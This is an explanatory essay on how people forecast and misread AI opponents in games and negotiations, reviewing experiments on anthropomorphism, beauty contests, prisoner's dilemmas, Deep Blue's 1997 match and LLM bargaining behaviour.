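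People can also reject a useful AI system because they judge it as they would judge a person. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 parents and expectant parents some mistakes by a parenting chatbot that was usually accurate. The mistakes were all equally useless, but some were closer to what a person might say. When asked which brand of car seat to buy, the chatbot might explain where to install the seat, or it might recommend a baby food. Of the participants who saw the less humanlike mistakes, 39% asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw the more humanlike ones. A person who answered a question about car seats with advice on baby food would probably be confused about much else, but the same mistake is weaker evidence that a chatbot will get other questions wrong.

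### Do people still make these mistakes?

Newer models have long overtaken ChatGPT 3.5 and Llama-2, so the failures above are out of date, but people's habits may have changed less. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. In *AI just keeps guessing* (2025), children predicted that an AI would solve visual puzzles because they found the puzzles easy themselves. One child reasoned that "AI kind of knows everything". The AI's mistakes then surprised the children.

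People expect an AI's choices, as well as its abilities, to resemble a human's, and the choices matter more to a negotiator. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) had people predict the choices that GPT-4o made on behalf of a human user. On a scale from 0 (what people themselves chose) to 1 (what GPT-4o chose), the average prediction was substantially closer to 0. A buyer who expects an AI seller to split the difference because a person would is making the same kind of prediction.

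*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 577 people saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The researchers planted one, three or five errors, on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. People who had seen errors on easy diagrams bid slightly less than people who had seen errors on hard ones (23 cents against 25), but the difference was not statistically significant.

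Failures on easy diagrams still lowered people's general expectations of AI more than failures on hard diagrams did. Among people who rarely read or watch anything about AI, those who saw five easy failures also bid significantly less than those who saw five hard ones. Anthis and colleagues suggest that an odd pattern of errors may not put people off as long as they can see it clearly. Their participants saw ten results in ascending or descending order of difficulty, while those who updated their forecasts in the mathematics experiment saw only one result. If this explanation is right, human projection is strongest when people have seen very little of what an AI can do, as is the case for a buyer at the start of a negotiation.

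### The case for treating an LLM as an agent

The intentional stance treats an AI system as a rational agent with goals. Human assumptions often mislead people, but the best argument for keeping this one is that it gives many predictions for very little work. A buyer who knows only that an AI seller works for a retailer can predict that it will prefer a higher price, keep its minimum price secret and take a rival's lower price seriously. The buyer needs no data and no knowledge of how the model works.

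The intentional stance may also work for LLMs in particular, because they learned from text in which people pursue goals, and developers train them further to follow instructions. In League and Dawson's wargame, nuclear use followed when they told one side to resolve the dispute on its own terms. A forecaster who knew of that instruction and took the intentional stance would at least have expected a harder line.

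Most of the errors described above come from assuming that an AI system finds the same problems difficult as people do, so they don't count against the intentional stance. A forecaster can assume that ChatGPT is trying to solve every mathematics problem without also assuming this. In practice, the two assumptions are hard to separate. According to *The roles of cognitive dissonance and normative reasoning in attributions of minds*, people who attribute goals and intentions to something also assume that it is rational, predictable and consistent. An LLM may not be consistent, even when each of its replies makes sense.

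### The case against

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that humanlike performance does not have to come from a humanlike mind. In *Role play with large language models* (2023), the cognitive scientist Murray Shanahan and two colleagues argue more specifically that a chatbot is best understood as playing a character. A forecaster can sensibly talk about what the character believes and wants, but should not assume that the underlying model has the same beliefs and goals.

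Their example is the game of twenty questions. A person thinks of an object and then answers questions about it, but a chatbot need not have settled on any object before it answers. When the other player gives up, the chatbot names something that fits its earlier answers, and if someone reruns that step, it may name something else that also fits. An AI seller with no minimum price in its instructions could work the same way. It might state a limit of $34.99 on one run and $31 on another, with no hidden number for the buyer to discover.

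The two views lead to different forecasts. Someone who takes the intentional stance expects a seller to pursue the same goal however the buyer phrases an offer, and to change course only when its information or incentives change. Someone who thinks in terms of role play expects the seller to follow whatever character the conversation so far suggests, so a change of tone could matter as much as a change of price, and the seller's "limits" could differ between runs.

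The wargame supports the intentional stance only weakly, because League and Dawson ran each version just a few times. It also fits the role-play view, because an instruction about a state's aims defines a character as well as a goal. The two views agree when the instructions describe a clear role with a clear goal, and the intentional stance is simpler to use in those cases. They disagree about facts that the instructions leave open, such as an unstated minimum price. The argument for the role-play view is stronger here, because an LLM can produce text without fixing such a fact in advance.

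Some failures fit neither view. When GPT-4.1-mini was the seller, it drifted towards the minimum price, which served neither its goal nor its role. Llama-2 70B correctly tracked which football players had swapped positions in one puzzle but failed on another with almost the same wording.

### Which assumptions to keep

A buyer can't test everything about an AI seller before making an offer, so some assumptions are necessary. A reasonable starting assumption is that the seller is working towards its operator's goal. This assumption takes no effort to make and produces definite forecasts. If the seller lowers its price for no reason, the buyer will soon see that the assumption is wrong.

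A buyer negotiating with an AI seller should first test the assumptions that people tend to get wrong and that would be expensive to get wrong. One is that a seller that argues well can also add correctly, so the buyer should check the total if the deal covers ten items with different discounts. Another is that the seller will find the same terms fair as a person would, so a buyer who plans to propose splitting the difference should not count on a yes. The buyer should also doubt that a stated limit is real, and can easily test it with a slightly lower offer.

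## Inferring an AI opponent's reasoning from its moves

A forecaster can try to work out the reasoning behind an AI opponent's move and use it to predict the next one. Researchers mostly study this in simple games, where everyone knows the rules and payoffs, so the main thing left to guess is how the other player thinks.

### Levels of reasoning

In a *beauty contest*, each player picks a whole number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to a fixed fraction of the average, often two thirds. The name comes from the economist John Maynard Keynes, who in 1936 compared professional investment to a newspaper competition in which readers picked the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs. The prize went to the reader whose picks best matched everyone's average preferences. *A Bayesian hierarchical model for inferring player strategy types* (2014) quotes him as saying that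 investors have to anticipate "what average opinion expects the average opinion to be".

Suppose a player expects the others to choose at random. Their average will be about 50, and two thirds of that is 33, so the player picks 33. Someone who expects everyone else to reason this way picks two thirds of 33, which is 22. Further steps lead to 15, 10 and 7, and a player who takes *k* steps picks 50 × (2/3)^*k*. Economists call *k* the player's *level*, so a random chooser is at level 0 and someone who picks 22 is at level 2. The picks approach 0 as *k* grows. If everyone picks 0, nobody can do better by switching, so this is a *Nash equilibrium*.

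But 0 is a good choice only if the other players choose it too. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI*, reports that people who played the two-thirds game in a well-known 1995 experiment chose 36.73 on average. The target was therefore about 24, and a player who had reasoned to 0 would have missed it badly. The best guess is one step beyond everyone else's, so a player's number gives a rough idea of how far they expect the others to reason, although someone can also pick 22 for no reason.

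### Students against ChatGPT and Claude

In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) used this game to find out what people expect of LLMs. In April 2024, 72 students in a laboratory played several versions of the contest against one another, then a three-player version against ChatGPT and Claude. This let the researchers compare each student's guesses against the two kinds of opponent. The winner of each contest got £3, or a share of it after a tie, and nobody learned any results until the end.

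The average guess in the three-player game was 29 against people and 23 against the LLMs. Half the students guessed lower against the LLMs, by 18 points on average, but more than a third guessed higher, by about 7. Much of the overall drop came from students who picked 0. 4.2% did so against people and 15.3% (11 students) against the LLMs.

Six of those 11 students said an LLM could reason its way to 0 or would already know the game. Four others expected the LLMs to cooperate by picking 0 so that all three players would share the prize. This reason is odd, because they would also share it equally if they all picked 25. Students who had shown strategic skill in other tasks picked 0 against the LLMs more often than the rest (about 36% versus 10%), but the difference was not quite statistically significant. The paper is also inconsistent about how many students had shown this skill.

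Practice may explain part of the drop, since every student played against people first. In three of the four sessions, the students had tried other versions of the contest before playing the three-player game against people. In those sessions, the difference between the two average guesses shrank from 6 points to 4 and was no longer significant. The share picking 0 still rose from 5.6% to 16.7%, though this increase also fell just short of significance.

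### Was zero a good forecast?

Barak and Costa-Gomes had given ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 the same problem two months earlier. Both models picked 50. Claude called 50 a balance between the risks of going too high and too low. ChatGPT also argued for the middle of the range, but called this strategy the "centipede game", which is a different game. A student who expected two zeros was wrong by 50 points on each opponent. The reasons students gave for expecting 0 did not fit how these two models played, though their confidence is unknown because they did not state probabilities.

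They still won, because if two players pick 50 and the third picks 0, the average is 33.3 and the target is 22.2, which is closer to 0 than to 50. Any guess below 50 would have won the whole £3. A student who saw only the payout could easily have taken it as proof that LLMs reason their way to 0.

Zero would not have won against every pair of opponents. If the other two players pick *a* and a higher number *b*, the target is two ninths of their sum, and 0 beats *a* only if *b* is less than 1.25 times *a*. Zero won in this case because the two chatbots gave the same answer. Against guesses of 10 and 50, the target would have been about 13, and the player who picked 10 would have won.

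Newer models tend to guess lower. Dolan describes a study by Iuliia Alekseenko and colleagues, who had five LLMs from 2024 and 2025 play 16 versions of the contest 50 times each. In the two-thirds game, the models' average guesses ranged from 2.80 to 22.24, so a forecast of 0 would have been nearly right for the lowest and well off for the highest. Guesses also varied with model size. Among Llama models, the largest came close to 0, while the smallest guessed as high as people or higher. Expecting LLMs to reason to the end was therefore a poor way to predict the chatbots the students faced and a better way to predict some later models, and the students had no way of knowing which kind they had.

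A low number is also weak evidence of how a model reasoned. In a two-player contest, 0 never does worse than any other guess, because the lower of two different numbers always wins. The LLMs in this study picked low numbers there as well, but none of them gave this argument. Someone who concluded from the low guesses that the models understood the game would have been wrong.

An AI's level of reasoning can also depend on instructions that its opponent usually cannot see. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had LLMs play an employee who decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. When the prompt told GPT-4.1 to predict the employer's choice before making its own, its average payoff rose from 18.5 to 27.8, about as high as people's. In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*,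 Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025) studied three older chatbots in trust games. They likewise found that telling a model to act selfishly or unselfishly changed its play more than switching to another model or another version of the game did.

Some models vary their level of reasoning. Sohail and colleagues also had GPT-5 play a disguised version of rock-paper-scissors against programs that reasoned at level 0, 1 or 2. It adjusted its depth of reasoning to each program and did better than people. A forecaster facing such a model has to predict how it will interpret the forecaster's own play. Other models are easier to predict. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, found that LLMs follow familiar human rules of thumb, such as switching moves depending on the last result, but apply them more rigidly than people do.

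### Expecting cooperation and exploiting it

In the beauty contest, players try to predict their opponents in order to beat them, so their guesses partly reveal their predictions. In games about cooperation, people's choices reveal much less about what they expect. In the best known of these games, the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each can gain by defecting whatever the other does. Someone who defects against a machine may expect it to defect, or may expect it to cooperate and want to take advantage of that.

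In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) told these apart by asking people for their predictions as well as their choices. In one game, the first player can either end the game with 30 points each or trust the second player, who can then give both players 70 points or take 100 and leave the first with nothing. The researchers also used the prisoner's dilemma and two variants of it, *chicken* and the *stag hunt*. In chicken, both players do worst if both defect. In the stag hunt, defecting against someone who cooperates earns fewer points than cooperating with them.

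| Game | Expected a human / an AI to cooperate | Cooperated with a human / an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (second player) | 79% / 83% | 75% / 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 59% / 52% | 49% / 36% |
| Chicken | 67% / 70% | 69% / 56% |
| Stag hunt | 78% / 79% | 86% / 80% |

None of the differences in expectations were statistically significant. People cooperated significantly less with the AI in the first three games, where they could gain by exploiting a cooperative partner, but not in the stag hunt, which offered no such gain. In another game, 22% of players repaid a kind act by an AI, while 43% repaid one by a person. Players who took advantage of their partner felt less guilty if it was an AI.

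The expectations were also fairly sound, because the researchers had programmed the AI to choose as people had chosen in the same games. They had told the players that it was being developed to reason much as people do, which may have led them to expect human behaviour. But players who read other descriptions of the AI did not expect less cooperation from it either. Anyone who inferred the players' forecasts from their behaviour would have wrongly concluded that they distrusted the AI.

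Willingness to exploit a machine also varies by country. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues found in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* that people in the United States cooperated less with artificial agents than with people, while people in Japan treated both alike.

### What a label changes

*Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) separated the effect of a partner's behaviour from the effect of its label. The researchers had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with either a person or a learning program, and misled roughly half of them about which it was. The program was slightly better than people at getting its partners to cooperate (46% of the time, against 41%). But people cooperated about ten percentage points less if they believed their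 partner was a bot, and the gap did not close over the 50 rounds. The researchers told another 190 people that players do better if they treat the bot as if it were human, but this made no difference.

The researchers did not ask for predictions, so the ten points could reflect pessimism about bots, a greater willingness to exploit them, or both. The label also affected how the program played. The program began by aiming for the payoff from mutual cooperation and lowered that target when partners defected, which made it less likely to try for cooperation again. The target fell further when people knew they were playing a bot. Players who treat a program as an opponent can therefore make it less cooperative, then take its behaviour as proof that they were right.

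In *When Trust Collides*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined what people assume about an opponent from its label. Thirty people played 50 rounds each against opponents labelled as a human, a rule-based program and an LLM. All three were GPT-4 Turbo, with the same instructions to maximise its score. Players cooperated with the opponent labelled as human 54% of the time and with each of the other two about 48% of the time.

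In interviews, the players described three different opponents. They expected the human to see the benefits of working together. They thought the rule-based program followed a pattern they could find, so they defected early to see how it would respond. They were more careful with the LLM because they thought it was learning about them. One player worried that it would "label me as someone who tends to betray". Some players got angry when the LLM defected, while one described the supposed rule-based program's defections as "just the fixed choices of code".

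Men cooperated more with the supposed LLM than with the supposed rule-based program, and women did the opposite, so the average for the two machine labels hides a difference. With only 15 men and 15 women, this may well be chance. The players also gave their interviews after the games, so their accounts can't be scored as forecasts. But their three accounts of how their opponent worked came largely from the labels, and after 50 rounds of play they had not worked out that all three opponents were the same.

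More recent work suggests that people do not always cooperate less with machines. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against GPT-5.2. People cooperated with it in 49% of rounds when they could not chat with it and in 84% when they could chat once before each game. When they could chat before every round, they cooperated with the AI at least as much as with another person.

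GPT-5.2 cooperated on its first move in at least nine games out of ten and rarely defected first. Its play best fitted *tit-for-tat*, a strategy of cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move, although it punished defection for longer than people did. But until somebody defects, an opponent that always cooperates makes the same moves as one playing tit-for-tat. Anwar and Georgalos give the same warning about their human players, who cooperated so much that their strategies could not be clearly identified from their moves.

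The difference between an opponent that always cooperates and one that plays tit-for-tat matters to someone thinking of defecting. In this experiment, each round gave a player 30 points for mutual cooperation, 17 for mutual defection and 37 for defecting against a partner who cooperated. Each game had an 80% chance of continuing after every round, so it lasted five rounds on average. Cooperating throughout would score about 150 points against either opponent. Defecting throughout would score 185 against the one that always cooperates, but only 105 against tit-for-tat (37 in the first round and 17 in each of the other four). The player could not tell from a run of cooperative moves which opponent they faced.

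### Kasparov and Deep Blue

The best-known case of someone reading too much into a machine's move comes from chess. In May 1997 Garry Kasparov, the world champion, played a six-game match against Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer he had beaten the year before. Near the end of the first game, which Kasparov won, Deep Blue was in a losing position and moved a rook to the far side of the board for no obvious purpose. The game ended one move later.

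*Man vs Machine*, a page on Kasparov's own website, says that the move puzzled him and that he put it down to "superior intelligence". Fifteen years later, the statistician Nate Silver published another explanation in *The Signal and the Noise*. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, had told Silver that a bug left the program unable to select a move, so it picked one at random. Coldewey's *Glitch may have helped supercomputer beat chess champ in historic match* quotes Campbell as saying that the bug may have led Kasparov to misjudge what Deep Blue could do, and that Kasparov did not consider a bug as an explanation.

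The chess position does not show whether the move came from a bug or from calculation. *The Man vs. The Machine documentary* (Friedel, 2014) reprints notes that the grandmaster John Nunn wrote in 1997, which show that the obvious alternative, a check with the same rook, also loses against the best reply. A program that had calculated this far might have had no reason to prefer the check, but a program choosing at random in a lost position could have made the same move. The evidence for the bug is therefore mainly Campbell's account, which is good evidence because he helped build the machine, though he gave it long after the event.

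Deep Blue won game two the following day. On its 36th move it could have sent its queen after two pawns. Nunn thought that most chess programs would have done so, and that Kasparov would then have had real chances to fight back. Deep Blue exchanged pawns instead and then used its bishop to shut down his counterplay. Kasparov wrote after the match that the machine had shown "a very human sense of danger" (quoted in Nautilus, *Why the Chess Computer Deep Blue Played Like a Human*, 2014). He also accused IBM of cheating, and many people suspected that a human had stepped in during the game. Nunn raised two other possible explanations at the time, very deep analysis and subtle programming.

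Popular accounts tend to confuse the two games. In a 2012 report for *Wired*, Finley attributes the suspicion of human help to the move that the bug produced, and quotes the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan praising it as "defending while ahead". But Deep Blue was losing when it made the rook move in game one, so Seirawan's description fits only game two. Kasparov's remark about a sense of danger also fits game two, where the machine turned down an immediate gain. The move he found most human was therefore probably the strong one in game two, which the bug does not explain.

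Silver also argues that the rook move shook Kasparov's confidence and led him to lose game two. The order of events fits this account, but Boyd (2015) is right to caution that nobody will ever fully know how the move affected his play. If Kasparov carried a lesson from the first game into the second, it was partly out of date. IBM's team could alter the program between games and, according to The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov*, had fixed the bug before game two.

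### Listing the explanations first

Kasparov's mistake in game one was failing to consider one of the possible explanations for the computer's move. Dennett described the habit of being slow to doubt that a machine is rational, and a player with this habit will find a plan behind almost any move. It is safer to list several processes that could have produced the move before choosing one. For a chess computer in 1997, the list would include an ordinary search, an unusually deep one, a programmer's special rule, a fault, a random choice and human help.

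A missing explanation can matter a great deal. Suppose, for example, that before game one Kasparov had thought a fault unlikely and a great leap in machine chess even less likely.

| Explanation | Probability before the move | Chance of such an odd move | Probability after the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search | 90% | 0.5% | 31% |
| Fault | 8% | 10% | 55% |
| Great leap in machine chess | 2% | 10% | 14% |

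The last column is the product of the first two figures in each row, divided by the sum of those products for all three rows. The odd move makes a great leap seven times as likely as before, but a fault is still the better explanation because it was more likely to begin with. If Kasparov leaves the fault off his list, the probability of a great leap rises from 14% to 31%, and thinking longer about the move's hidden purpose would not correct the error.

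An LLM that picks 0 in a beauty contest game may have reasoned to that answer, remembered it from its training data or followed an instruction to act like a clever player. If it remembered the answer, it may do much worse in a game that nobody has written about. An LLM that defects may be punishing its partner, following its instructions or producing one of several replies that were about equally likely. A player who can't tell which explanation is right should give each of them some weight when predicting the next round.

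A player can sometimes choose well without knowing which explanation of an opponent's moves is right. Kasparov resigned game two in a position he could probably have drawn. Deep Blue had just moved its king to the wrong square, which gave him a chance to draw by perpetual check, as his friends pointed out the next morning. A player who resigns is predicting that the opponent will not throw away the win. Kasparov had good reason to predict this if the machine could calculate everything or had a grandmaster's help, but even then he would have lost little by playing a few more moves. If it was a strong program that still made mistakes, playing on would probably have saved him half a point.

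## Inferring an AI negotiator's goals from offers and emotions

Unlike the players in most of the games above, a buyer does not know what each outcome is worth to the other side. The buyer has to use an AI seller's offers and reactions to infer its minimum price, its deadline and how much its operator values a quick sale.

### The cues people use

Human negotiators usually look first at the other side's opening offer, which hints at how much that side hopes to get. They then watch the concessions. If a seller comes down from $34.99 to $33.00, then $32.20, then $31.90, the shrinking steps suggest a limit a little below $31.90. A concession that follows one by the buyer suggests that the seller reciprocates, while one just before a deadline suggests that the seller needs the deal.

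A program can produce similar patterns from a formula. *LLM Rationalis?* describes a classical model of bargaining in which concessions depend only on time. For a seller, it amounts to:

price asked = opening price − (opening price − minimum price) × *t*^*k*

Here *t* is the share of the available time that has passed, and *k* determines whether the seller concedes early or late. Suppose a seller opens at $34.99 and has a minimum of $30. Halfway through, it asks for $32.50 if *k* is 1, $34.37 if *k* is 3, and $31.03 if *k* is 1/3. All three versions would sell for $30 in the end, so a buyer who infers a high minimum from small early concessions will sometimes be badly wrong.

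Displayed emotion is another cue. *An Interpersonal Approach to Emotion in Social Decision Making* (Van Kleef et al.) proposes that people use one another's emotions as information when they make decisions. *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) reviews research showing that anger wins concessions only from people who have poor alternatives to the deal. Negotiators who turn from positive to negative emotion also win more than those who are negative throughout. One possible reason is that the other side can tell which offer caused a change of mood, while constant irritation could be about anything.

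### Reverse appraisal

*Reverse appraisal* is a theory of how people infer a person's goals from the emotions that person shows. *Inferring Intentions from Emotion Expressions in Social Decision Making* (Gratch and de Melo, 2019) starts from the common view in psychology that emotions arise from *appraisal*, the judgement of an event against one's goals. People feel joy when an event helps their goals and sadness when it harms them. They feel anger when someone else caused the harm and they have the power to respond, and guilt when they caused it themselves and broke a social norm. An observer who sees both the event and the emotion can reason backwards to what the person wanted.

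For example, a seller who gets angry at an offer of $18 seems to want much more, to blame the buyer and to be able to do something about it, such as sell to another customer. Sadness at the same offer suggests that the seller wants more but can do little about it. A buyer might therefore expect the angry seller to walk away and the sad one to keep talking.

In *Reading People's Minds from Emotion Expressions in Interdependent Decision Making* (2014), de Melo, Carnevale and colleagues tested the theory in five experiments. In the first, people played a repeated game of cooperation and defection against computer-generated characters. Some characters smiled after both players cooperated and showed regret after exploiting the participant. Others smiled after exploiting the participant and showed regret after both cooperated, as if they had missed a chance to do so. People cooperated more with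 the first group. Both groups used the same smile and the same look of regret, so the difference in cooperation came from when each expression appeared.

The second experiment replaced faces with text. A character might write "I do not like this outcome and I blame myself for it" instead of looking regretful. The text had the same effect on cooperation as the face, which matters for AI sellers because most of them have no face.

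The other three experiments examined how the faces influenced cooperation. In one, participants reported after each round how good they thought the outcome was for the character and whom they thought it blamed, and these judgements statistically accounted for the effect of the faces on cooperation. In another, participants saw the character show joy, sadness, regret or anger after each possible outcome. They inferred, for instance, that an angry character disliked the outcome and blamed them for it, and these inferences accounted for how much cooperation they expected next. In the last experiment, participants were told the character's appraisals directly and formed very similar expectations.

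This is good evidence about how people infer intentions, but it doesn't show that their inferences are correct. In the first experiment, every character played tit-for-tat whatever its face showed, so its expressions didn't help predict its next move. Players could also miss this mistake, because a player who defected when a character looked competitive would see it defect in the next round, and could easily take this as confirmation that it was competitive.

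People's facial expressions can help others predict what they will do. Gratch and de Melo describe an experiment by Stratou and colleagues (2015) in which pairs of people played a similar game over a video link without talking. Players who smiled were more likely to cooperate. Their opponents seem to have noticed, since they were more likely to defect against someone whose face signalled cooperation. People therefore have some reason to infer intentions from expressions, but they learned to do so from other people, who have goals.

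### Changing only the label

De Melo, Carnevale and Gratch, in *People's Biased Decisions to Trust and Cooperate with Agents that Express Emotions*, ran a similar experiment but told some participants they were playing another person and others they were playing a computer agent. All of them played the same program, which defected first and then followed tit-for-tat for the rest of the 20 rounds. The researchers recruited 126 people and analysed the 84 who had seen the program express both joy and guilt.

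| What participants believed | Cooperation when expressions were cooperative | Cooperation when expressions were competitive |
|---|---|---|
| Playing a human | 73% | 55% |
| Playing a computer agent | 64% | 54% |

The expressions had a statistically significant effect on cooperation among people who thought they were playing a human, but not among those who thought they were playing a computer. The researchers concluded that people are biased against computer agents, but their data do not establish this, because the effect did not differ significantly between the two groups (*p* = 0.49). It is safer to conclude that the expressions affected cooperation overall, and that 84 people were too few to tell whether believing they were playing a computer weakened the effect.

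A larger experiment found a clearer effect on offers. In *Do As I Say, Not As I Do* (2016), De Melo, Marsella and Gratch gave each of 194 people 20 lottery tickets to divide with a counterpart. Participants offered an average of 7.13 tickets when they thought the counterpart was a person and 6.29 when they thought it was an agent deciding on a person's behalf, although both counterparts followed the same script.

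Participants seem to have offered the agent less because they cared less about the person behind it, rather than because they expected it to accept less. Everyone played two versions of the game. In the *ultimatum game*, both sides get nothing if the counterpart rejects the offer. In the *impunity game*, the proposer keeps their own share even after a rejection. Participants offered much less in the impunity game (5.15 tickets, against 8.27), so the risk of rejection clearly mattered to them. But the difference between offers to humans and offers to agents was about the same in both games, even though proposers had a financial reason to predict the response only in the ultimatum game.

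Participants' offers also rose from 6.33 tickets to 7.09 when they programmed an agent to make them. The researchers think that people who set a policy in advance think more about their reputation. If so, an AI seller that follows a person's instructions may offer fairer terms than the same person would face to face.

Neither experiment measured how guilty participants felt. In the first, the program's face displayed the guilt. Karpus and colleagues provide better evidence, having found that people feel less guilty after exploiting an AI than after exploiting a person.

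Neither experiment directly measured whether people inferred their counterpart's mental states. De Melo and colleagues explain their results by citing brain-imaging studies in which regions associated with thinking about other minds were active when people played against a human but not when they played against a computer. In one of these studies, people cooperated with computers as often as with humans, so thinking less about a counterpart's mind does not always change people's choices.

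### How language models bargain

LLMs do not always bargain as people do, which makes the usual cues less reliable. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 people trade coloured chips for real money in groups of three. Each player knew what the chips were worth to them, but not what most of the chips were worth to the others. The researchers then gave groups of LLMs the same starting positions.

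In the version with three kinds of chip, people achieved 59% of the greatest possible gain from trade, and GPT-4o achieved 62%. People tended to propose swapping about equal numbers of chips, and others often refused. The LLMs made cautious proposals, sometimes offering up to five chips for one, and the other LLMs usually accepted. Some of these proposals would have lost the proposer money. A program written for this game asked for more chips than it gave. Others often refused its proposals too, but it did better than both people and LLMs.

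If a person offered five chips for one, another player would probably conclude that the person had little use for those chips. That conclusion is risky when the offer comes from an LLM that makes generous offers by habit. The models in this experiment date from 2024 and played only against copies of themselves, and the habit may have faded in newer models. Still, the comparison shows that someone who knows only how well a negotiator usually does can mispredict its next offer.

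In the house-price negotiation from *LLM Rationalis?*, several models also failed to protect their own limits, which were a minimum of $225,000 for the seller and a maximum of $235,000 for the buyer. Model sellers often revealed their minimum early, against their instructions. Model buyers anchored on $225,000 and barely moved, while human buyers centred their offers on about $230,000.

The researchers also varied each side's bargaining power by changing how urgently it needed a deal and how good its alternatives were. Each model played only against itself. The models tended to concede more when they were strong and less when they were weak, although people normally read firmness as a sign of strength. When the prompts included details about the house and comparable properties, only GPT-4.1-nano held firmer when it was strong. The other models were about equally firm in either position, or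 firmer when they were weak, so inferring their bargaining position from their firmness would have been uninformative or misleading. Even GPT-4.1-nano's prices did not follow bargaining power. It settled at $235,000, the best possible price for the seller, both when the buyer was strong and when the seller was weak.

An LLM may also identify what the other side wants without using that information. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model negotiate ten terms of a car sale, such as price, colour and warranty. In some negotiations, the researchers told one side which terms mattered most to the other. The model's written reasoning reflected this information. By the middle of a negotiation, informed buyers had identified the seller's priorities with more than 70% accuracy.

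AI sellers that knew the buyer's priorities mostly gave buyers what they wanted, whereas a person who knew that a buyer badly wanted a particular colour would probably ask for something in return. On a scale from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (ideal), telling only the seller about the buyer's priorities raised the buyer's average result from 0.65 to 0.72 and lowered the seller's from 0.45 to 0.40. When the researchers then required both sides to name something to ask for in return for each concession, the deals were no more efficient and more negotiations ended without a deal.

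The final price depended strongly on the first price either side proposed, but only weakly on how much each side cared about price. This limits how much inferring goals can help predict the outcome, since a forecaster who knew exactly how much each side cared about price would have predicted the final price less well than one who had seen only the opening proposal. The main results come from one model, Qwen3-235B, and the goals of a more skilful negotiator would probably affect the price more.

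Some outcomes can be predicted without inferring an AI negotiator's goals. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, nine models reached agreement in 98.9% of 9,840 negotiations with one another. Someone who predicted a deal every time would almost always have been right, but would not have known the terms.

### People against GPT-5.4

All the LLM results above come from models bargaining with other models. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026), 78 people bargained in a laboratory with either another person or GPT-5.4. In each of ten rounds, two players took turns proposing how to divide 100 points, over up to three stages. Delay reduced the value of each player's share. If they agreed at the second stage, the player who had moved first kept 60% of their share and the other kept 40%. At the third stage, these fell to 36% and 16%.

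People opened by offering 41.7 points to other people and 38.2 to GPT-5.4. They accepted 85% of offers of less than half from other people and 86% from the AI, rising to 98% when the AI's earnings might go to another participant. Participants who faced the AI reported less anger and disappointment, and were slightly more likely to say they had probed for the lowest offer it would accept.

Before the negotiations, the researchers asked participants to predict the average offers that people and the AI would make at each stage. Participants expected similar offers from both, and they overestimated how generous the AI's opening offers would be and how long negotiations would last. They gave single numbers without probabilities, so their calibration cannot be measured. The researchers did not ask for new predictions after the ten rounds, so it is unclear whether experience corrected the errors.

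GPT-5.4 offered exactly 40 points in 253 of its 260 opening offers, so anyone who predicted the same offer as last time would nearly always have been right. This regularity depended partly on the prompt, since the model chose 40 only 75% of the time when the researchers later asked it to explain its offer as well.

Participants may have made good offers without making good predictions. The researchers tested every possible opening offer on the model 100 times. It accepted 30 points 62% of the time, 34 points 84% of the time and 38 points 98% of the time. After a rejection, it usually offered the person 60 points, worth 36 after the delay. At these rates, a person who opened with 30 would earn about 57 points on average, and one who opened with 34 or 38 would earn about 61. Participants' average offer of 38.2 was therefore close to the best one. But they could have arrived at that offer just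 by caring less about a machine's earnings, and their overestimates of the model's generosity suggest that they had not understood it especially well.

An observer could also easily infer the wrong goal from the AI's rejections. In 40 of the 41 cases where GPT-5.4 rejected a person's opening offer, its own counteroffer would have earned it less than the offer it turned down. When people do this, economists usually conclude that they are willing to accept less in order to punish unfairness. But a negotiator who cared that much about fairness would probably not open by keeping 60 points for itself. The model may have miscalculated how much it would lose by delaying, or reproduced a human pattern from its training text, and an observer cannot tell which from the rejections alone.

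Other direct comparisons give mixed results. Fu and colleagues describe an experiment by Chen and Huang (2026) in which human retailers bargained with LLM suppliers. The outcomes mostly resembled those of bargaining between people, but the LLMs got higher prices when the retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers. Fu and colleagues also report that Shen and Jin (2024) found consumers adjusted their counteroffers less when an algorithm made the offer, because they thought its offers were more accurate and better informed. An AI seller can more easily bluff a buyer who assumes this.

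### A test that separates two explanations

Suppose a buyer has raised their offer three times, and the AI seller has lowered its price each time. The buyer thinks there is a 70% chance that the seller reciprocates concessions, and a 30% chance that it follows a fixed schedule like the formula above. If the schedule is fixed, the buyer can wait for the price to fall instead of raising their offer again.

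Raising the offer again will not help the buyer tell the two explanations apart. If both give a 90% chance of another concession, seeing that concession leaves their probabilities at 70% and 30%. The buyer could watch twenty such exchanges and feel more certain each time that the seller reciprocates, without gaining any evidence for it.

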